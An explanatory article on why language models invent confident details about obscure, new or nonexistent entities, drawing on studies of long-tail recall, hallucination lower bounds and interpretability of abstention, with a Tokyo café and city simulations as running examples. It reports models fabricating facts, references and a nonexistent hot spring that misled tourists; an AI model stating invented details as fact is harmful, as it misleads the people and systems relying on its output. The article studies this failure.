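# Fabricated descriptions of obscure entities by language models, and their effects on simulations built from them

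## What a fabricated description is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a confident and detailed description of almost any place, person or product, including many they have almost no information about. This causes problems when other software treats the description as a record. One example is CitySim, a simulator of city life in which a language model plays 1,000 residents of Tokyo who plan their days, travel and form opinions of the places they visit. Bougie and Watanabe (2025) report in *CitySim* that the model occasionally hallucinated when it wrote visitors' assessments of "recent or less-known" places, and that this can make the simulation's results inaccurate. They mention this in one sentence in their list of limitations and give no count or example.

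A hypothetical café on a Tokyo side street is small, with eight seats at a counter. It gets noisy at lunchtime, sells curry as well as coffee and closes on Mondays. Six people have reviewed it online, and nobody has written about it anywhere else. A program gives a language model the café's name and requests a visitor's opinion. The model produces a paragraph about the quiet upstairs room, the sofas, the baked cheesecake that regulars order, the slightly high prices and the Monday closing. The café does close on Mondays but has no sofas, and the model describes both details in equally confident wording.

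### How a model comes to write it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "the café's speciality is its", most of the probability might go to "coffee", "homemade" and "cheesecake". The probabilities always add up to one, so some continuation is always available. The program samples a token, meaning it draws one using these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Sampling is usually partly random, so a second request may produce a different answer. Common settings also discard the least probable tokens before the draw (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*).

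The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set the weights in pretraining. The model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The training text for OLMo, a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect, contains 7.4 trillion tokens, according to Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. A model's training text stops at some date, called the training cutoff. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can reproduce from its weights after training, without a document to consult or an internal table of cafés to look things up in.

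A pretrained model only continues text. In post-training, developers train it on sample conversations and ratings of its answers so that it responds to questions and follows instructions. For example, a user might instruct it to speak as a 34-year-old office worker who has just had lunch.

An agent simulation wraps ordinary code around a model of this sort. For each simulated resident, or agent, the code keeps a persona (age, job, habits), a location and a memory of earlier events. At each time step, it assembles some of this into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and carries out the action the model returns, such as a trip to a point of interest (POI), a place on the simulation's map. After the visit, the code prompts the model for an appraisal, the agent's assessment of the place. CitySim stores the result as the agent's belief about the POI, a set of scores that affects where the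 agent goes next. Because the agent has not actually been to the café, its impressions can come only from the model's weights and whatever description of the place the prompt contains, unless someone supplies a menu or some reviews.

### False, unfounded, or both

A fabricated description is specific detail about an entity (a particular named thing, such as a person, place, product, event or work) that has no basis in anything the model was trained on or given. It can be true or false. Suppose a model says that a small café closes on Mondays, but the six reviews it has seen of the café don't mention opening days. The detail is fabricated even if it is correct, since many small cafés close on Mondays and the model could have guessed right. If one reviewer had mistakenly written "closed Tuesdays" and the model repeated this from its training text, the detail would be false but not fabricated.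 A correct guess gives people who build on the model's output no reason to trust its next one.

The research literature mostly uses a broader word, hallucination, and defines it in more than one way. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) applies it to fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies it only to output inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treats correctness about the world as a separate property, factuality. Its example is a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, when by December 2024 the right answer was Paris. The model's answer agrees with its training data, so it is a hallucination under the first definition but only out of date under the second. The choice of definition "directly shapes what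 a benchmark measures" (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026), so two studies that both report hallucinations may have counted different things.

When a model is given a document, its output can be checked against that document as well as against the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the document. Researchers call a contradiction of the input an intrinsic hallucination. They use the term "extrinsic hallucination" less consistently. Bang and colleagues mean output inconsistent with the training data, while Alansari and Luqman mean additions that the source text neither states nor contradicts. Such additions can be true. In Alansari and Luqman's example, an answer correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice*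 and then adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text does not mention. If the café's map listing gives "eight seats", a description of a room for thirty contradicts it, whereas the cheesecake is an addition. A check that looks only for contradictions would miss the cheesecake.

Showing that a detail has no basis in a model's training text is hard, because most developers do not publish that text. Bang and colleagues work around this with two kinds of questions. They draw some from Wikipedia, assuming that developers trained their models on it, and ask others about things that do not exist, where no training text could help. The café fits neither case, because its six reviews may or may not be in the training text, and an outsider usually cannot find out.

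Appraisals are further complicated because some invention is useful in a simulation. Alansari and Luqman separate hallucination from creativity partly by intent, since creative output is deliberate and serves a goal. A simulated visitor's bad mood is creative in that sense, and nobody would call it an error. The price of the coffee, however, is a claim about a real place. "Cosy" falls between the two because it expresses a taste but also implies something about the room.

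### Four cases

The café as described is an obscure entity, meaning it exists but only a little has been written about it. A good answer would contain only what the six reviews support. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give a similar example about a person. Given the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model without the relevant information about her may continue with "Portland". They call such an error an unassociated hallucination, because the output depends little on anything the model has learned about its subject.

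Now suppose the café opened a month after the training cutoff. Even if it has 5,000 reviews by now, the model was trained on none of them. Badhe and colleagues call facts of this sort the "New Tail", and note that models often give outdated information about them or miss the change altogether. In this case, the model might describe the bookshop that used to occupy the premises.

Other names refer to things that have never existed. Bang and colleagues tested models on made-up names such as Storyhouse, a supposed bookstore in Hong Kong, and illustrate the failure with an answer that praises the shop's unique collections. A tour company's website recommended the Weldborough Hot Springs in Tasmania, in an article that a marketing contractor had produced with AI. Saueurs (2026), in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, reports that a group of 24 drivers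 from the mainland made a detour to find them. Weldborough is a real village that has never had hot springs. The only good response to a question about an entity that never existed is abstention, which means saying that one does not know or cannot identify it.

The last case is an obscure fact about a famous entity, such as the closing day of one branch of a worldwide coffee chain. The model was trained on plenty of text about the chain, and that text can cause the error. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears alongside Chicago. The association can lead a model to name Chicago as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. They call this error an associated hallucination. It is debatable whether this is also a fabrication, because the answer draws on a real association in the training text, though not one that supports the claim.

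In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model has invented an entity or misdescribed a real one. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, had models recommend doctors in the main cities of the 100 largest US metropolitan areas and checked the names against a federal register. Without web search, the models produced complete-looking entries, with titles and street addresses, for doctors whom the register did not list in the city. Some of these were probably real suburban doctors, because the matching covered only the principal city. Many others shared a name with a clinician in another city altogether, so the person existed but the local practice did not. It is even harder to tell a new café from an imaginary one, because the training text contains nothing about either and only an outside record can show which is real.

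### Measuring how well known something is

Calling an entity obscure requires a measure of its popularity, and researchers have not agreed on one. Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, the usual term for facts that appear rarely in text. *TailNLG* (2026) reports that long-tail entities have no agreed definition either, and sets its own using Wikidata, an open database of facts. It counts an entity as long-tail if it has fewer recorded facts than the top 20 percent of entities, which together hold 80 percent of all the facts. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines four measures into one score: page views, links from other entities, neighbours in a database and the length of the entity's Wikipedia article.

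Most studies use Wikipedia page views as a substitute for the amount of training text about an entity. OLMo's training data are open, so the two can be compared directly. Mozafari and colleagues counted mentions of 2,000 entities in that data and compared the ranking with the ranking by page views. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across the whole sample it was 0.76, but among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type it averaged only 0.10, and for locations it was about zero. The sample included only the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, which raises the overall correlation, while the narrow range within the rare group lowers the correlation there. Even so, page views seem to be a poor guide to how much training text there is about obscure entities.

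*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures a model's familiarity with an entity by the average log probability the model assigns to the tokens of the entity's name, and compares this with page views. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models. This measure of familiarity is rough, because a name made of ordinary words would probably score as familiar even if the entity never appeared in the model's training data.

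Other pairs of measures agree much less. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares how often entities occur in Wikidata and in Dolma, a public training corpus, and finds a correlation of 0.255. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares page views, mentions in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and the number of database facts that point to each entity, for 35,868 entities. The rank correlations range from 0.24 to 0.35. For example, ESPN and Dell each have at least 15 facts pointing to them but appear once in the sampled text.

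This is not so odd, because the measures record different people's behaviour. Page views reflect what readers look up, document counts reflect what writers choose to write about, and database links reflect what editors add. Timing also matters, so Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting page views at the end of 2024, when OLMo's training data end. Later attention (they mention Greenland) could not have affected the model's weights. For a famous entity, perhaps none of these totals is the right measure. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that a model's recall follows page views less closely than how often the subject and the answer occur together in the training text.

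A café normally has no Wikipedia article, so its popularity has to be measured by reviews or visits. Ibrahim and Zaki use the number of Google reviews to measure visibility and the star rating to measure quality. In their random sample of 216 operating US restaurants, drawn from municipal inspection lists, the median was 357 reviews. *A Relational Model of Neighborhood Mobility* (2025) describes a much larger dataset of 666 million reviews, mostly from 2015 to 2021, covering 4.96 million US establishments of all kinds, an average of about 134 each. Six reviews is very few by either standard, at least if Tokyo is similar to the United States.

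A business with few reviews can still have many customers. *Predicting Healthcare System Visitation Flow by Integrating Hospital Attributes and Population Socioeconomics* (2026) points out that younger and more digitally active people are more likely to post reviews. The 35 hospitals in that study, all in Harris County, Texas, had between 2 and 3,763 Google reviews, and even the hospital with 2 presumably treats many patients. A café full of elderly regulars could be busy every day and still be almost absent from the web, which would make it obscure by every measure relevant to what a language model could have learned about it.

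## Why models store rare facts poorly

Suppose one review in the model's training text says that a café closes on Mondays. In pretraining, that sentence makes "Mondays" slightly more probable after the words before it. The algorithm then adjusts the same weights for trillions of other tokens, some of them about cafés that close on Tuesdays or not at all. These later updates can easily overwhelm the effect of a single mention. If another hundred pages mentioned the same fact, each of them would raise the probability again.

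Repetition matters most for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, 1977. A model can learn addition from examples and then add numbers that weren't in them, but nothing about a novel implies its publication date. Most of what a visitor could report about a café, including the seats, menu and prices, is also arbitrary.

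### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of repetition. For each of a large set of quiz questions, they counted the training documents from which a model could have learned the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The researchers found them by running entity linking over 2.1 terabytes of training text. Entity linking matches names in a text to entries in a database, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person.

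A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers therefore read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. The counts of relevant documents are therefore too high, but this has little effect on a comparison between questions with 10 documents and questions with 10,000, as long as the share of useless documents is similar in both groups.

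Researchers tested several families of models, including BLOOM. The largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters (individual weights), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that the model's errors on rare facts weren't simply due to harder questions.

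Predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly requires counting the training documents that mention the question's subject and answer together. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the total number of mentions of either one no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly. Millions of pages about a worldwide coffee chain are therefore little help with the closing day of one branch.

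This evidence is correlational, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text. Then they picked 100 questions from each band of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but about equally poorly on questions that had only a few. It was also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall and may explain a small part of the drop.

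Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, one quadrillion (10¹⁵), for "competitive" accuracy on such questions. Both figures lie so far beyond the data that they show only that modest growth would not be enough. More text of the same kind would not help much either, because the five public text collections the researchers compared covered the same facts well and the same facts badly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

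### Stored but hard to recall

Later work complicates the idea that rare facts are missing from the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but failed to produce in answer to an ordinary question. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, about 100 words long, up to the point where the answer appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the answer. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without the passage.

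GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Recall differed much more between the two groups. The model could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. When it could write out its reasoning before answering, it recalled about 96% of the popular facts and 83% of the rare ones.

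The test for recall was stricter than the test for storage. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but it counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered all four questions, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. Some of the gap between storage and recall therefore comes from the definitions. This does not explain the gap between popular and rare facts, since the same tests were used for both.

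Smaller models stored fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to store 85% of them and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to store 23%. Even the least-viewed facts in this study come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training data, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other sources. A café with six reviews and no Wikipedia article is much more obscure than anything they tested, and extra reasoning recovered far fewer of the facts that the models had not stored than of those they had.

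### Interference between facts

A model does not keep each fact in a separate place, so it can hold a fact and still fail to recall it. Allen-Zhu and Li, cited in *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), estimated that a model can hold roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 2 gigabytes. The 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo take up thousands of times more space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists interference between stored facts among the reasons models lose rare knowledge. It also lists the small share of training updates that rare facts receive, the awkward way tokenisers split some names, and compression of the model after training.

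Smith and colleagues describe interference by treating each stored fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. In three dimensions, only three directions can all be at right angles to each other, and any further direction must partly overlap with those. A model has to store far more than N facts, so its facts overlap too, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up a little of many others as noise.

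Two directions chosen more or less at random in N dimensions typically overlap by 1/√N, which is 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. A larger model has more dimensions, so it has less noise from this overlap. The strength of a fact's signal depends on how often the fact appeared in training. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise, so a rare fact needs a larger model.

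This also suggests why models need so many dimensions to store rare facts. In text, a few concepts are very common and a huge number are rare. Smith and colleagues estimated from 65,026 scholarly concepts that the frequency of the k-th most common one falls roughly as k to the power −1.23. If signal strength is proportional to frequency, the number of concepts above the noise grows as the number of dimensions to the power 0.41. Recalling ten times as many concepts would then take about 290 times as many dimensions. The researchers present this argument as a motivation for the curve they fitted, and they acknowledge that other curves could also fit the data.

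### A law for recall

The curve relates recall quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the size of the model and the frequency of the topic:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the amount of training text about the topic, and α, β and γ are constants to estimate from data. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, following a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

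To estimate the constants, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from broad ones such as energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. These counts served as S. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service, SourceVerify, looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the published record. Matching details raised the score and contradictions lowered it. The researchers then multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the topic.

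Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked it against human reviewers without using Smith's ratings. Its results matched the reviewers' 94.4% of the time, and its only errors were failures to confirm real papers.

The main fit used 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It gave α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, values that make sense only if P is in billions. The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounted for 42%, and topic frequency added nearly 18 points. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.05.

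With these constants, a model with 70 billion parameters should score about 0.58 on climate change (1.2 million works) and about 0.19 on biometric voter registration (171 works).

Smith and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which are easier to use for rough estimates in the middle of the range. Within the Llama family, each tenfold increase in model size raised quality by about 0.22. Across the four families, each tenfold increase in topic frequency raised it by about 0.08. Going from a topic with a million works to one with a thousand would therefore lower quality by about 0.24, slightly more than the gain from replacing a 7-billion-parameter Llama with a 70-billion-parameter one. A tenfold larger model would roughly make up for a topic 600 times rarer. However, the two slopes come from different fits, and the constants of the S-shaped curve give a figure of about 1,600, so the estimate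 is useful only as an order of magnitude.

The researchers describe three regimes along the curve:

- **Floor.** The smallest models produced templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.
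- **Ramp.** Here quality rises steadily with size and topic frequency, and many references are real papers with some details wrong. The share of fully verified references was 30% for Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion.
- **Ceiling.** Gains level off for well-covered topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

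The sofas and the baked cheesecake look like the café equivalent of the floor. They are typical café features that a model would fall back on if it had no usable signal about a particular café. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, to bring the rural dropout topic up to 0.90. The rounded constants above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are again extrapolations well past the data.

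The references that larger models recalled correctly were typically to less-cited papers, which also supports the link between repetition and recall. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

The law should not be applied to cafés as it stands, because the models were tested only on citing papers. The researchers also could not see the training text, so they used catalogue counts as a substitute. A topic with more works offers more different papers to remember as well as more repetition of each, and the count cannot separate the two. Citing papers was also easier than writing an appraisal in one important respect, because each model could list the papers it knew best, whereas in a simulation the code picks the café.

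### A lower bound from facts seen once

Even a model with unlimited capacity would have trouble with facts missing from its training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often a calibrated model must produce falsehoods in that case, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to questions and "I don't know" answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

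The argument starts with Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen.

Suppose a model's training text contains many statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, while someone else's might appear only once, in an obituary. The singleton rate is the share of these statements that are the only mention of that person's birthday. If it is 20%, then about 20% of future birthday questions, drawn from the same mix of people, will concern someone whose birthday was not in the training text.

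The model has no basis for an answer about those people. Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from this by using a simpler task, sorting true statements from random false ones. They use the model as the sorter and accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday).

The sorter is wrong half the time on average on birthdays missing from the training text, because the true date looks no different from the others. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice the sorter's error rate, because both kinds of sorter error imply false output. If the sorter accepts a false date, the model must give that date a probability above 1/364, so it will sometimes produce it. If the sorter rejects true dates, the model must give them very little probability. A calibrated model (explained below) still produces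 low-probability answers about as often as they occur in real text, and most of those answers are false because true dates make up so little of their probability. Doubling the sorter's error rate of one half on missing birthdays gives one, so the rate of false output is at least about the share of birthdays that are missing, which the singleton rate estimates.

With the corrections included, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

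error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term 2/|E| accounts for lucky guesses and for "I don't know" being a valid answer. If some questions have more wrong answers than others, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The term with N accounts for chance variation in which facts appear in the training text, and it shrinks as the text grows. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration.

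With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion birthday statements and a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0), the term 2/364 is about 0.0055 and the term with N is about 0.0050. The model must answer at least 18.9% of questions with a false birthday, close to the 20% that Kalai and colleagues quote. With only a million statements, the term with N grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 7.7%. The researchers also proved that the bound is nearly tight, since a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training text and gives every date equal probability for the rest would have an error rate of about 20%.

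The bound would hold even if a model recalled every singleton perfectly, because the singletons are used only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text altogether. A larger training text does not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, and that developers remove duplicate text.

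The bound is no use for some facts. The café's closing day has only six wrong answers, so 2/|E| is 0.33, which is more than the whole 20%. A model may still get the day wrong, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that every option is equally likely to be right, but some closing days are more common than others, and a model that always answered "Monday" might do fairly well. The original version of the theorem makes a comparable assumption about the facts missing from training. *Innovation* (2026) shows that if part of that assumption is dropped, the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough.

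*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship between the singleton rate and the error rate experimentally and found that it broadly holds, but its strength varies a lot between models and datasets. The singleton rate is therefore better for predicting which kinds of fact models will tend to get wrong than for predicting an exact error rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of their paper. Capitals appear repeatedly in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

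Scholarly references do not fit this pattern. Papers are usually mentioned several times, on their authors' websites, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, but models still invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a weakness in how the model represents the information, since a plain database of the same titles would be more reliable. The kind of interference that Smith and colleagues describe would be one such weakness. Both problems could affect the café, because its opening hours may not appear in the training text, and if they do, the signal is probably too faint for the model to recall.

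### Why abstaining escapes the bound

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A language model's calibration is measured against real text. In the bound, δ is the difference between how often the model produces answers above the probability threshold and how often those answers appear in real text.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model produced above-threshold answers too often or too rarely, scaling the probabilities of all those answers down or up slightly would improve its predictions of the training text, and training would tend to find that improvement. Consistent with this, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after post-training.

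A model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. Real text about birthdays mostly gives dates, so a model that never gives one is badly miscalibrated. Its δ is close to 1, and the bound drops below zero. A calibrated base model can also say "I don't know", but only about as often as its training text does, which is rarely, because people seldom write web pages about cafés they know nothing about.

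The bound therefore applies to base models. Simulations normally use post-trained models, and post-training can teach a model to abstain, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Whether post-training teaches a model to abstain depends partly on how developers score answers, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

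## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model with no usable information about a café can guess, inventing details such as sofas and cheesecake, or it can abstain. Which it does depends partly on whether the café's name activates internal signals of familiarity, and partly on what developers rewarded in post-training.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models for such signals. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted a model for facts about each one. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. The labels are rough because a model can correctly guess a fact about a film it has no information on.

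When a model processes a name, each of its layers represents the latest token as a long list of numbers, or vector. Because of superposition, one vector mixes many concepts. Researchers can separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is the amount of that direction in x, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of amounts above zero, so nearly all the amounts are zero for any given token. The few active directions often correspond to something a person can name, such as a sentiment.

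Ferrando and colleagues recorded which directions were active at the last token of each name. They scored each direction by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. For example, a direction active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then picked the direction whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. This ruled out directions that worked for only one type, such as cities. To find a direction for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction and applied the same rule.

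This gave one direction for known names and one for unknown names, and the best candidates were in the middle layers. The "unknown" direction was active for "Michael Joordan", the film *20 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The pattern also held for 283 songs that came out after the training cutoff.

To find out whether these directions affect what a model does, the researchers added them to its vectors while it was answering, a technique called steering:

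new x = x + αd

Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, and it normally abstained on some of them. Adding the "unknown" direction made it abstain on nearly all of them, while adding the "known" direction made it abstain slightly less often. Editing the weights so that no layer could produce the "unknown" direction reduced abstention a lot. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the researchers added the "known" direction.

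The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The additions were also large, about twice the length of the vector. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can control abstention, but not how much they contribute to it in normal use.

The "known" and "unknown" directions also affect how a model looks up facts. Attention heads copy information from one token to another. In Gemma 2, early heads collect the whole name at its last token, and later heads copy attributes from there to the place where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction to a famous name reduced that weight, and adding the "known" direction increased it. If a model answers a question about an unfamiliar café, it probably relies more on the rest of the prompt and on what cafés are usually like.

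A model can have this signal and still fail to report it. When asked whether it was sure that it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know.

### Abstaining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. The researchers approximated parts of the model with 30 million features, which play much the same role as the directions above. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened each other, then tested the result by changing features in the original model.

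One prompt was the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", about a person the model had no information on. Without the chat format, the model completed it with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat what sport Michael Batkin plays, the model generated an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

The researchers attribute the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seems to be active by default in any conversation between a user and the assistant. "Unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to switch on by default when a name appears, strengthen this group. The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to the basketball player, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses the group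 for Michael Batkin, so the model declines to answer.

Boosting the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words like "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. For the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name a paper. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known entity" and "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts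 of a large language model* (2025) describes such cases as misfires, in which the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

A model could make the same error with a new branch of a worldwide coffee chain. The chain's familiar name may keep the model from saying it does not know, even though it has no information about the branch. The error might be less likely with a café that has an unusual name and six reviews.

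The evidence comes from a handful of prompts. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to change features by large amounts to see an effect. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model abstain about Michael Jordan, so the account is incomplete. The researchers also did not test role-play, and the default may be weaker when a prompt has the model speak as a 34-year-old office worker instead of answering an ordinary question as an assistant.

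### Answering by default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reports the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The 784 test questions, on science, history, culture and cinema, covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training text, and events after the training cutoff. One obscure question was who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else.

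| Type of question | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model never abstained on an obscure fact. Nearly all the questions about events after its knowledge cutoff named a year, and its refusals almost always opened with a phrase about that cutoff, so the year seems to have triggered them. A question that only names an obscure café doesn't contain that cue.

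Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 directions for signs of each behaviour. Several directions correlated with abstention, including one that was active in all 147 cases. No direction marked wrong answers in general, and the strongest candidates reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, and that this produces a false answer when the model lacks the fact.

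Steering mostly changed how an answer began. On 30 questions that the model had got wrong, strong steering towards abstention made nearly every answer open with words like "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals and the rest still gave an answer. Strong steering in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left most correct answers unchanged.

The search could have missed a signal because the autoencoder accounted for only about half of the variation in the model's vectors. Kazei also applied it to the final layer at the last token of the prompt, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found their directions in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

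Some evidence for such a signal comes from a larger model of the same family, Qwen3-4B. For *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether the entity was real. One pair asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They averaged the model's vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Adding this direction in some middle layers made the model abstain more often on new questions about fictional entities, and also on questions about real ones. Subtracting it made the model abstain less often, and random directions had no effect.

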